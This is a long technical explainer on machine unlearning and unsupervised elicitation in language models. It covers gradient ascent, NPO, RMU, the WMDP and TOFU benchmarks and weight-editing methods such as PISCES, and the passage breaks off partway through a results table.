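# Removing knowledge from trained language models, and eliciting what they know without labels

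## What it means for a model to hold, lose or reveal knowledge

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some specified knowledge. The term is used in both cases, so it leaves unclear which has happened. Unsupervised elicitation means trying to get a model to show what it knows when nobody can supply correct answers to train it on. Both concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and both depend on the difference between the answers a model gives and the information in its internal numbers.

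People say that a model knows the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948 if it reliably completes "The founding year of the World Health Organization is" with "1948". But nobody can open the model's files and find a line that states the year.

### Where a model keeps a fact

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are the model's weights, or parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it turns a particular text into an output. Questions about the WHO and about football produce different activations from the same weights.

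Training begins with random weights. The algorithm compares the model's prediction with the right answer, measures the error (the loss, L), and moves every weight w a small step in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w), the gradient, gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. In pretraining, the right answer is the next token (a word or word fragment) in a very large body of text, and the result is a base model. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a base model into an assistant and to teach it to refuse certain requests. Many unlearning methods are also a kind of fine-tuning.

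Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each token enters a transformer as a list of numbers, its embedding, which comes from a table that is itself part of the weights. Attention layers then move information between positions in the text, and between them sit multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, or feed-forward layers), which process each position separately. MLPs make up about two thirds of a transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that they work somewhat like a memory with keys and values. Leaving out minor terms, an MLP computes

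FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the incoming activation. Each key kᵢ is a pattern that x may match more or less closely, f turns the match into a coefficient, and the layer adds that much of the value vᵢ to its output. On this picture, a key that responds to text about the founding of international bodies might have a value that makes "1948" more likely as the next token.

Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer model. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key in the top layer responded to passages about television shows, and one in a lower layer responded to phrases ending in a time range. But the memory is spread across many keys rather than holding one fact in each. A typical passage activated hundreds of keys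 per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value in the layer.

More recent theory makes the overlap precise. Models that place each fact in its own neuron cannot account for how many facts language models store per weight, according to Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*. They proved that an MLP is equivalent, after a rescaling of its features, to a memory that lays facts on top of one another. In the simplest version of such a memory, each fact links a key kᵢ to a value vᵢ, and one matrix holds the sum of all of them, W = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ. Looking up fact i then gives

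W kᵢ = vᵢ (kᵢ · kᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ (kⱼ · kᵢ)

The first term is the wanted answer, and the second is interference from every other fact with a similar key. Because W stores only the sum, someone who has only W cannot delete one fact like a row from a table, and a careless attempt will also alter facts with similar keys.

Token embeddings, as well as MLPs, hold some of a model's knowledge. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) argue in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that erasure methods confined to MLPs fail partly for this reason. Where knowledge is stored also varies between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models and found that the Qwen-based ones held their factual associations more in attention than in MLPs.

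### Why people want knowledge removed

The oldest motive for removing knowledge from a model is privacy. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the deletion of their personal data, but it is less clear what deletion means for a neural network than for a database. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed part of this question at Ireland's request in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The board considered that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when nobody designed the model to reproduce it. If the developer processed the data unlawfully, a regulator may order corrective measures, up to erasing the model itself where that is proportionate.

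France's regulator, the CNIL, holds that people can exercise their rights over a model as well as its training data, unless the model counts as anonymous. But its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* concedes that doing so on the model itself presents "particular and unprecedented difficulties". *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises that a company should usually handle a single person's request by dropping the record from all future training runs, which leaves the existing model unchanged. It argues that companies can guarantee and audit this today, whereas unlearning is not yet reliable or verifiable enough to support compliance.

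Copyright raises a similar question about what a model contains. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, in a case where ChatGPT had reproduced lyrics from nine songs in response to simple prompts. The court treated the lyrics as physically fixed in the model, so the memorised text was itself legally a copy, separate from any copy on a user's screen (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in both the model and its outputs. The judgment was at first instance and not yet final when Meese wrote.

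The third motive is to remove dangerous expertise, such as knowledge of how to attack computer systems or make biological weapons. Developers usually train models to refuse such requests, but users can get round refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat the safety training. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) make the case for also removing the knowledge from the weights, because a jailbreak cannot elicit knowledge the model does not have. Filtering the training data and repeating pretraining would also keep the knowledge out of the weights, but they consider this impractical because the datasets are so large.

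### Exact unlearning, and why it gave way to approximations

Much of the field nevertheless judges unlearning methods by comparing them with retraining without the unwanted data. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) bases its definition on this comparison. When a developer makes a trained model unlearn a person's data, the unlearning counts as exact if the resulting distribution of models is identical to the one that training without that data would have produced. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data rarely end with the same weights.

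We can't remove a person's data from a model by working out its effect on the weights and subtracting it, because each training step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced. One example therefore influences every later update, and nobody has an efficient way to trace that influence through a deep network.

Bourtoule and colleagues limited each record's influence in advance with a scheme called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). The developer divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, so each record affects only one model. The developer adds each shard's data in slices and saves the model's weights before adding each slice. The system answers a query by taking a vote over the models' predictions. To delete a record, the developer finds the model trained on it, returns to the last weights saved before the record's slice was added, and retrains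 from there without the record.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of purchases (for 8 deletion requests) and 2.45 times as fast on photographs of house numbers (for 18), and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. It did worse on harder tasks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model saw too little data to learn the task well. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy to around two points. Sharding also stopped saving time once the number of requests reached about three times the number of shards, because by then most shards needed retraining.

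A language model gets its abilities from training one very large network on as much text as possible, which leaves little room for twenty smaller networks and a thousand saved copies. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, judge the overhead of SISA prohibitive at that scale. Researchers have turned instead to approximate unlearning, which starts from the finished model and tries to end up near the retrained one. One formal version asks that for any set τ of possible models,

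Pr(unlearned model in τ) ≤ e^ε · Pr(retrained model in τ) + δ

Setting both ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning, and larger values allow more difference. The methods commonly used on language models don't guarantee that the information is gone.

### Two goals with one name

A model retrained without the data is the right target for a deletion request, but it can be the wrong target for removing dangerous knowledge. In the WHO example, suppose a publisher asks a developer to unlearn one encyclopedia article that mentions the year 1948. A model retrained without the article will still answer "1948", because many other pages contain the same fact. This fully satisfies the publisher's request, since the article no longer influences the model, but it doesn't help someone who wanted the model not to know the year.

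The second goal is for the model to lose a piece of knowledge or a capability, whatever data it came from. Suslik and colleagues, who pursue this goal, want a model to score at chance on questions about a concept (25% on a test with four options) while keeping its performance on everything else. Their definition does not involve a retrained model.

Which tests are useful depends on the goal. Researchers often check unlearning with membership inference, which estimates whether a particular text was in the training data. Deeb and Roger point out that this is the wrong measure for preventing misuse, since a model can lose every trace of a document and still know a dangerous fact it contained. Whatever the goal, developers usually work with a forget set of examples that represent what the model should lose, and a retain set that represents what it should keep. When they can, they also train an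 oracle model from scratch without the unwanted material, for comparison.

### Removal and suppression

If a model that used to answer "1948" now answers "I don't know", the information may have been removed or only suppressed. Removal means that the weights no longer contain the year, so no method can recover it unless the method itself supplies it. In suppression, the weights still contain the year but the model no longer outputs it, and a rephrased question might be enough to recover it.

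Deeb and Roger explain removal with a thought experiment, which they also state formally. If the WHO had begun in 1949 instead of 1948, and all the training text had given that date, the weights after true removal should not differ in any predictable way from the weights after removal in our world. A wrong answer is therefore not proof of removal. If a model must choose between 1948 and 1949 and picks 1949 every time, its answers still depend on the truth, and anyone who notices the pattern can infer the right year. A model without the information would pick each year about half the time. Deeb and Roger restrict the test to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge, because a model that knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out most years without having learned the date.

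Definitions based only on outputs tend to blur the difference between losing knowledge and not revealing it. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines the task as bringing the model's output distribution as close as possible to that of a retrained model. In principle this covers every input, and an unlearned model that matched the retrained one on all of them would reveal nothing more than the retrained one does. In practice evaluators try a limited number of prompts, and a model can match on those while its weights still hold the fact. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a recent case. Standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten specific information, but the researchers could still draw that information out by changing the questions and using strategic prompts.

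Whether suppression is enough depends on the reason for removing the knowledge, and the surveys disagree about harmful knowledge. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may demand removal, while suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. Shankar and colleagues say harmful knowledge must be truly forgotten, because an attacker who has the weights can undo suppression. The attacker's access explains most of this disagreement. Suppression may hold up reasonably well when a company keeps the weights on its own servers and monitors how people use the model, but it offers much less protection once anyone can download the weights and fine-tune them. For copyright, Shankar and colleagues think suppression is sufficient, because the harm lies in verbatim output. The Munich ruling conflicts with that view, since the court also objected to the copy inside the model.

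### Knowledge that answers do not show

Hidden knowledge can also arise without unlearning. A base model predicts likely text, so if its prompt looks like a quiz sheet full of mistakes, it may give a wrong year, such as "1949", even though its weights carry the right one. Training an assistant on human ratings creates a related problem, because it rewards answers that raters believe, even when the raters are wrong. Researchers use the term latent knowledge for what a model's weights or activations carry, whether or not its answers express it.

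In the WHO example, someone can easily look up the year and fine-tune the model on correct answers, called labels. Labelling is harder when people cannot settle the question, such as whether a long program contains a flaw that every reviewer has missed. If people label such examples anyway, the model learns to reproduce their judgement, including their mistakes. Unsupervised elicitation tries to draw out what the model knows without using labels.

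One approach reads the activations directly. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations a on some statement and estimates a property of it, such as the probability that the statement is true. The usual form is linear:

p = σ(w · a + b)

where w and b are the probe's own small set of weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers normally fit w and b on labelled statements, so an unsupervised method has to find them in some other way. Probes have a further limit, which is that they see only what the model computes on a given text. Deeb and Roger give the example of models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs activations on hazardous material. Probes on these models do poorly, yet jailbreaks can still draw the knowledge out, so it must have survived in the weights.

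Suppressed knowledge matters for both unlearning and elicitation. If unlearning only suppresses the WHO's founding year, the model still holds the year as latent knowledge, and eliciting it without supplying it shows that unlearning did not remove it. A failed attempt at elicitation is much harder to interpret, because the knowledge may be absent or the method may be too weak to reach it.

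## Removing knowledge by further training

To unlearn by fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a loss that falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, usually with an added term that rises if it gets worse on the retain set. The methods differ mainly in the forget term. Many of their problems depend on whether that term has a minimum and what the model does when it reaches it.

### Running training in reverse

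The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to answer y after prompt x. Gradient ascent flips the sign, so the developer minimises

L_GA = E[ log π(y|x) ]

where E means the average over the forget set. In the WHO example, each step makes "1948" less likely after the question about the founding year. Training on the forget set made its answers likely in the first place, so running the process in reverse should roughly undo it.

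This loss has no lower bound. Cutting the probability of "1948" from 10% to 1% lowers its logarithm by 2.3, and every further tenfold cut lowers it by another 2.3. The gradient also grows as the model forgets. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show this in *Negative Preference Optimization* for a simple classifier, where the gradient on the right answer's score is proportional to 1 − π(y|x). This factor is 0.1 when the model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, and 0.99 when it gives 1%. In ordinary training the factor shrinks as the model learns, so the weights settle, but in gradient ascent it approaches 1, so each further step moves the weights about as far as the last. Because facts share weights, this movement soon damages knowledge unrelated to the forget set.

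Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse, and they measured it on the TOFU benchmark. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors and supplied 20 questions and answers about each, so the material could not have been in any model's pretraining data. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. They can also fine-tune a second copy on only the remaining authors, which gives them an oracle model with little compute.

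TOFU has two main scores. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the oracle, using the probabilities each assigns to answers about the forgotten authors. Researchers usually count a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, because the test then finds no significant difference between the two models. Model utility measures how well the model still does on everything else. Maini and colleagues ran several existing methods on the benchmark and found that none unlearned effectively.

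Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open model from Meta. Forget quality on the 1% task peaked at the sixth training step and then got much worse. On the larger tasks it never reached 0.05. The model's utility dropped quickly towards zero, and it began to produce gibberish. A developer can stop training early, but the right moment to stop varied between cases with no clear pattern.

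The usual repair is to add a retain term, which gives gradient difference:

L_GD = −L_forget + λ L_retain

Here L_forget and L_retain are the ordinary prediction losses on the forget and retain sets, and λ sets the weight of L_retain. A common variant replaces L_retain with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions on the retain set have moved from those of the original model. This trains the model to keep its original predictions on that set, including any mistaken ones.

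The retain term slows the damage, but −L_forget still has no floor, and in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues gradient ascent with a retain loss collapsed too. The two terms can also work against each other, since a step that makes "1948" less likely may lower a probability that the retain term is holding up. Ren and colleagues describe several remedies. One rescales the two gradients to the same length before combining them:

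g = g_r/‖g_r‖ − g_f/‖g_f‖

where g_r and g_f are the gradients of the retain and forget losses. Unless the two point in exactly the same direction, a small step against g lowers the retain loss and raises the forget loss. Another remedy freezes the weights that matter most for the abilities the developer wants to keep.

### A push that fades

Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the forget term itself. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of training assistants on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. NPO drops the preferred answers and treats every answer in the forget set as a rejected one. Its loss is

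L_NPO = (2/β) E[ log(1 + (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^β) ]

where π_ref is the probability the original model gave and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. As the answer's probability falls towards zero, so does the loss, and it can go no lower. The gradient is the one from gradient ascent multiplied by a weight for each example:

W = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

Suppose β = 1 and the original model gave "1948" a probability of 90%. At the start π equals π_ref, so W is 1 and NPO's gradient is the same as gradient ascent's. When the probability has dropped to 9%, a tenth of its starting value, W is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. At 0.9%, a hundredth of the starting value, W is 0.02/1.01, or about 0.02, and the gradient is nearly zero. Examples the model no longer answers therefore contribute almost nothing to the update, which then comes mainly from the retain term and the examples not yet forgotten.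 A smaller β delays this. With β = 0.1, W is still about 0.77 at 0.9%, and as β approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent.

NPO slows the drift of the weights but doesn't stop it. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. In their 2024 experiments on TOFU, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that kept forget quality above 0.05 on the 10% task while preserving most of the model's utility. With more weight on the retain loss, it could also make the model forget 50% and even 90% of the authors. The model's answers about forgotten authors were fluent but wrong, and followed much the same sentence patterns as the right ones.

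*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared the gradients of the two methods on TOFU and found that NPO, with its gentler push, removes the targeted data less strongly than gradient ascent does. The weight W depends only on the probability of the answer as worded in the forget set, so training eases off once that probability is low enough, even if the model would still give the year in reply to a differently worded question.

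### Training towards a different answer

Developers can avoid the runaway loss by training the model on new answers to the old questions. If ỹ is the substitute answer, the loss is

L_sub = −E[ log π(ỹ|x) ]

This is ordinary training, so the loss cannot fall below zero, and the gradient shrinks once the model has learned the substitute ỹ. The difficulty is choosing ỹ.

In the best-known attempt, *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter novels. They fine-tuned it on versions of the material in which plausible generic text replaced what was specific to the books. The original model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, while the fine-tuned model completed it with "a talking cat and a dragon". When a prompt had Ron and Hermione going somewhere, the original model continued with the Gryffindor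 common room, and the fine-tuned model continued with the park, where they would play basketball. The new completions are fluent because the replacement text was fluent, but Zhang and colleagues note that such text has to be carefully crafted. A reply, *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), argued that removing Harry Potter from the model was harder than the original paper had reported.

Random incorrect answers take less work. The developer pairs the WHO question with "1931" in one training example and "1962" in another, so that the model spreads its probability over wrong years. If the developer uses the same wrong year every time, the model learns a new falsehood. The right year never appears among the varied answers, so a model that has learned the pattern well will pick it less often than chance on a multiple-choice test. Deeb and Roger's argument about 1948 and 1949 applies here, since someone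 who notices which year the model avoids can work out the right answer.

Refusal training teaches a model to give a reply such as "I don't know" in place of the true answer. Some versions use DPO, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the true answer as the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also claimed ignorance when asked commonsense questions. Ren and colleagues class training on refusals or incorrect answers as suppression by design, because it teaches a new response and leaves the old knowledge in place. They class gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, though they also review evidence that these methods often only suppress knowledge.

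Maximum-entropy training picks no substitute answer at all. The entropy of the model's prediction for the next token is

H = −Σ p_v log p_v

where p_v is the probability of token v and the sum runs over all V tokens in the vocabulary. It is highest, at log V, when every token is equally likely. The developer minimises log V − H on the forget set, and this reaches its floor of zero when the model's predictions are completely uniform. If a question has four options and the developer applies the loss to those four alone, the model ends up guessing at 25%, with no bias against the right answer.

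A uniform prediction over the whole vocabulary is less natural. With 32,000 tokens, each gets a probability of about 0.003%, so "1948" is no more likely than "banana". A model that had never learned when the WHO began would still answer with a year. In a small experiment with two possible answers, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on coin-flip labels for the forget set, which is the two-answer equivalent of maximum entropy. It was the only method they tried whose predictions on the forget set were not very close to the retrained classifier's, probably because the retrained classifier still favored one answer or the other based on what it had learned from the remaining examples.

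### Disrupting the activations on hazardous text

The losses described so far target particular answers. This suits a benchmark such as TOFU, where the developer has every example used to teach the model about an author. Dangerous expertise is harder to specify with particular answers, because it comes from many documents and an attacker may ask about any part of it.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced a test and a method for this case in *The WMDP Benchmark*. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of more than $200,000. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, they kept to knowledge that is related to the hazardous material or leads up to it, and discarded questions that experts flagged as sensitive. A low score therefore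 suggests that a model lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, because the model may be unable to combine that knowledge into a working plan. There is no oracle model to compare against, so the aim is a score close to 25%, as expected from guessing.

The method is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). The developer picks a layer of the network, keeps a frozen copy of the original model, and draws a random vector u of length one, which stays the same throughout training. If h(t) is the updated model's activation at that layer for token t, and h₀(t) is the frozen model's, the losses are

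L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over tokens of hazardous text

L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over tokens of harmless text

L = L_forget + α L_retain

The number c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets the weight of the retain term. On hazardous text, training pushes the activation for every token towards this same meaningless vector. The later layers then receive activations they cannot easily process, and the model's answers become incoherent. On harmless text, the activations stay close to their original values. Both terms are squared distances with a floor of zero, so RMU has no built-in tendency to diverge as gradient ascent does. It also takes little compute, because the developer needs to update only the chosen layer and the two before it.

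Li and colleagues used biology papers and passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as the forget set, and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They did not train on the WMDP questions. They also did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. The table gives their 2024 results as the percentage of questions answered correctly. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge on which guessing also scores 25%.

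| Model | WMDP biology, before → after | WMDP cybersecurity, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Three earlier methods did far worse than RMU on Zephyr-7B. SCRUB, the best of them on biology, lowered the biology score only to 43.8, and it cut the model's rating on a test of conversation from 7.33 to 1.43. RMU lowered that rating only to 7.10.

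The MMLU averages obscure large losses in two subjects. RMU preserved scores in college biology and college computer science, but scores fell steeply in virology and computer security, the two MMLU subjects closest to the forget set. MMLU has 57 subjects, so if they all counted equally, losing 28 points in each of two subjects would lower the average by only about one point.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the retain set, since general Wikipedia text gives little indication of which parts of virology to keep. They had collected retain sets of harmless biology and computing text, but RMU worked better with unrelated text, because training on related material could restore the unwanted knowledge. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) partly attributes the problem to the random vector, since RMU disturbs the activations regardless of which features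 they carry. It proposes a more selective disturbance for cases where harmful and harmless knowledge overlap in the activations.

Li and colleagues also acknowledge that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since they changed only three layers. Ren and colleagues likewise classify RMU as suppression.

### Forgetting against keeping

All these methods involve some version of the same trade-off. The more strongly training emphasizes the forget set over the retain set, the less often the model gives unwanted answers, but the more training damages what the developer wants to keep.

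At some settings, however, the two goals improve together. On the 10% task in TOFU, Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the retain loss in NPO from 0 to 5. As the weight rose from 0 to 2, both utility and forget quality improved. They guess that the retain loss preserves the normal form of an answer while NPO removes the specific fact, so the resulting model resembles one that never learned the fact. Above 2, utility kept rising but forget quality fell, possibly because the retain loss outweighed the forget term.

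A newer experiment shows how much the balance depends on the model. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught three models the birth dates, addresses, occupations and employers of 5,000 invented people, then tried to make each model forget 1,000 of them. They gave every method the same training budget. In each cell below, the first number is how much the model still recalled about those 1,000 people, and the second is its utility. An ideal method would match the bottom row, which gives the scores of a model trained only on the other 4,000 people.

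| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.78 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.79 / 0.90 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.36 / 0.51 |
| Gradient difference | 0.03 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.50 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.52 / 0.90 | 0.04 / 0.85 | 0.56 / 0.89 |
| NPO with a KL retain term | 0.74 / 0.91 | 0.61 / 0.88 | 0.78 / 0.88 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.57 / 0.90 | 0.20 / 0.75 | 0.44 / 0.91 |
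| Trained without the data | 0.03 / 0.90 | 0.05 / 0.92 | 0.04 / 0.90 |

Gradient ascent and gradient difference removed knowledge mostly by wrecking the model. Adding a KL term to NPO protected utility, but Llama and Qwen then forgot almost nothing. Plain NPO came close to the ideal on Mistral but fell well short on Llama and Qwen. Because the training budget was fixed, these results show only one point on each method's trade-off between forgetting and utility, and gradient ascent would probably have done less damage if it had stopped sooner.

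Some harmful knowledge may be impossible to separate fully from useful knowledge, because attackers and defenders need the same facts. For such cases, Li and colleagues suggest offering the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, though the developer still has to guard the original.

### How the methods rank now

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU, with 27 tuning trials for each. It scored each model on forgetting, privacy and utility. The privacy score uses membership inference and is high when the model treats the forgotten text much as a model that never saw it would. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a single very low score pulls it down. The table shows five of the methods.

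| Model | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Trained without the data | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO that drops the comparison to the original model, came first. Gradient difference caused by far the most forgetting but came last, because it made the true answers much less probable than they would be in a model that had never seen them. That is a failure when the goal is to honor a deletion request, since the unnaturally low probabilities can reveal whose data the developer removed. It matters much less when the goal is to remove dangerous knowledge, and without the privacy score gradient difference would rank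 near the top. Dorna and colleagues warn that other ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings.

The ranking of methods also changes with the model and the setting. Yu and colleagues ran 20 published methods on their three models and tested each result as an agent, a model that works through a task in steps and can call tools such as a search engine. Their score multiplies three measures of how well the model withholds the forgotten details, preserves the retained ones, and still works as an agent. FLAT, which trains refusals, scored highest on Llama (0.76), RMU on Mistral (0.73), and LoKU, which updates only a small set of added weights, on Qwen (0.74).

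SimNPO, which ranked first on TOFU, left all three models unable to work reliably as agents. The same happened in 32 of the 60 combinations of method and model, including a maximum-entropy method on Llama and Mistral. The count for Llama overstates the damage somewhat, because the Llama agent already failed on about half of the questions before any unlearning.

Yu and colleagues found that none of the 20 methods demonstrably removed the information. Even after NPO on Mistral, the most successful case in their five-method comparison, the model chose the right detail from four options 40% of the time, compared with 14% for the model trained without the data.

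## Removing knowledge by editing the weights that store it

When a developer removes knowledge by fine-tuning, the gradient determines which weights change. Localize-then-edit methods first search for the weights that store the unwanted knowledge, then change only those, often by calculating their new values directly. If the search finds the right weights, the edit should do less damage to other knowledge and leave less of the unwanted knowledge for later training to recover.

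### Editing one fact at a time

The approach grew out of tools for correcting a model's facts. ROME (rank-one model editing) treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Draco Malfoy", "father" and "Lucius". It relies on causal tracing, which disrupts the model's processing of a question and then restores one component at a time to see which ones bring the right answer back. ROME then changes the output matrix of a single MLP layer. In the simple memory described earlier, where looking up key k in matrix W returns Wk, the following edit makes k return a new value v′:

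W ← W + (v′ − Wk) kᵀ / (k · k)

The edit also changes the output for every other key that overlaps with the edited one, in proportion to the overlap. MEMIT, ROME's successor, spreads its changes over several layers and can make thousands of edits at once, as Shankar and colleagues describe. A later method, AlphaEdit, restricts each change to directions that do not affect the knowledge to be preserved.

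In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) adapted weight-editing methods to delete facts and found that they often failed to delete even a single one. Traces of the old answer remained in the activations of intermediate layers, and some rephrased questions still led the model to give it.

Removing a whole concept is harder still. To remove Harry Potter with MEMIT, a developer has to list every character, place and event stored in the model, and every relation between them, then edit each one. Any fact missing from the list stays in the model.

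### Editing a concept through its features

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) introduces PISCES, a method that avoids the list by finding the concept itself in the weights. It edits the value vectors vᵢ described earlier, which an MLP layer multiplies by its neurons' activations and adds up to form its output. Each vᵢ is a row of a weight matrix, so changing it changes the model permanently. But deleting every vector that responds to Harry Potter would also damage a lot of other knowledge, because a concept is often spread over many vectors, which often encode other concepts too.

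PISCES separates the mixture with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small additional network that describes an activation h as a combination of a few features from a very long list:

m = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec m + b_dec

The list m has many more entries than h, and each entry m_f gives the strength of one feature. The matching column of W_dec, written w_f, is that feature's direction. The function σ sets most entries to zero. Training minimises

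‖ĥ − h‖² + λ Σ_f |m_f|

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of h, and the second rewards using few features. Researchers hope each feature will then correspond to something a person can recognize, though the loss does not require this.

Other researchers had already published SAEs for the output of every MLP layer in Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Since that output is a sum of the vectors vᵢ, Gur-Arieh and colleagues passed each vᵢ through the SAEs' encoder and decoder matrices.

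The first step in removing knowledge of Harry Potter from Gemma was to find the features related to it. Multiplying a feature's direction w_f by the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final activations into token scores, shows which tokens the feature promotes or discourages. One feature's list included "Weasley", "Hogwarts", "Malfoy" and "ffindor", along with fragments of computer code. A program picked out features whose lists contained enough Harry Potter words, and a person discarded the poor matches, leaving five features.

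PISCES then finds the MLP vectors that contain those features. For each feature f, it edits only the vectors in which the feature's strength is at least τ·m̂_f, where m̂_f is the feature's greatest strength in any vector of its layer. It leaves the others alone because the SAE never reconstructs a vector perfectly, and the errors would add up over thousands of vectors.

In each chosen vector, PISCES sets the feature's strength to −μ·m̂_f, then multiplies the edited list of strengths by W_dec and replaces the old vector with the result. For example, if the greatest strength is 2, τ = 0.5 and μ = 10, PISCES edits every vector with a strength of at least 1 and sets the feature's strength to −20. It flips the sign for neurons whose activation is usually negative on Harry Potter text, since the edit would otherwise promote the concept.

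After an edit of this kind, Gemma gave the first name of Draco Malfoy's father as "Lionel". The model edited with MEMIT still gave the correct name, "Lucius", and the model treated with RMU, which disrupts activations, produced rambling text about riddles.

Setting a feature to zero would remove its contribution from the vector. The large negative value instead makes the layer suppress words such as "Hogwarts" that it once promoted. The effect on the concept is stronger than zeroing, but the edited weights still depend on what the concept was, so the edit is not strictly removal.

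Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested eleven concepts, with 50 open-ended questions on each. They compared PISCES with MEMIT, AlphaEdit, RMU and ELM, which fine-tunes a model to treat the target concept like a harmless one. In the relearning test, they fine-tuned each edited model on text about the concept with the answers filtered out. The table gives scores as a percentage of the unedited model's, with Gemma first and Llama second. Lower scores are better in the two columns about the concept, and higher scores are better in the others.

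| Method | Concept | Related topics | MMLU | Coherence | Concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 / 24.5 | 38.0 / 58.7 | 56.9 / 92.8 | 49.5 / 88.5 | 52.1 / 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 / 73.6 | 40.1 / 77.2 | 57.0 / 80.7 | 76.1 / 80.9 | 79.5 / 102.3 |
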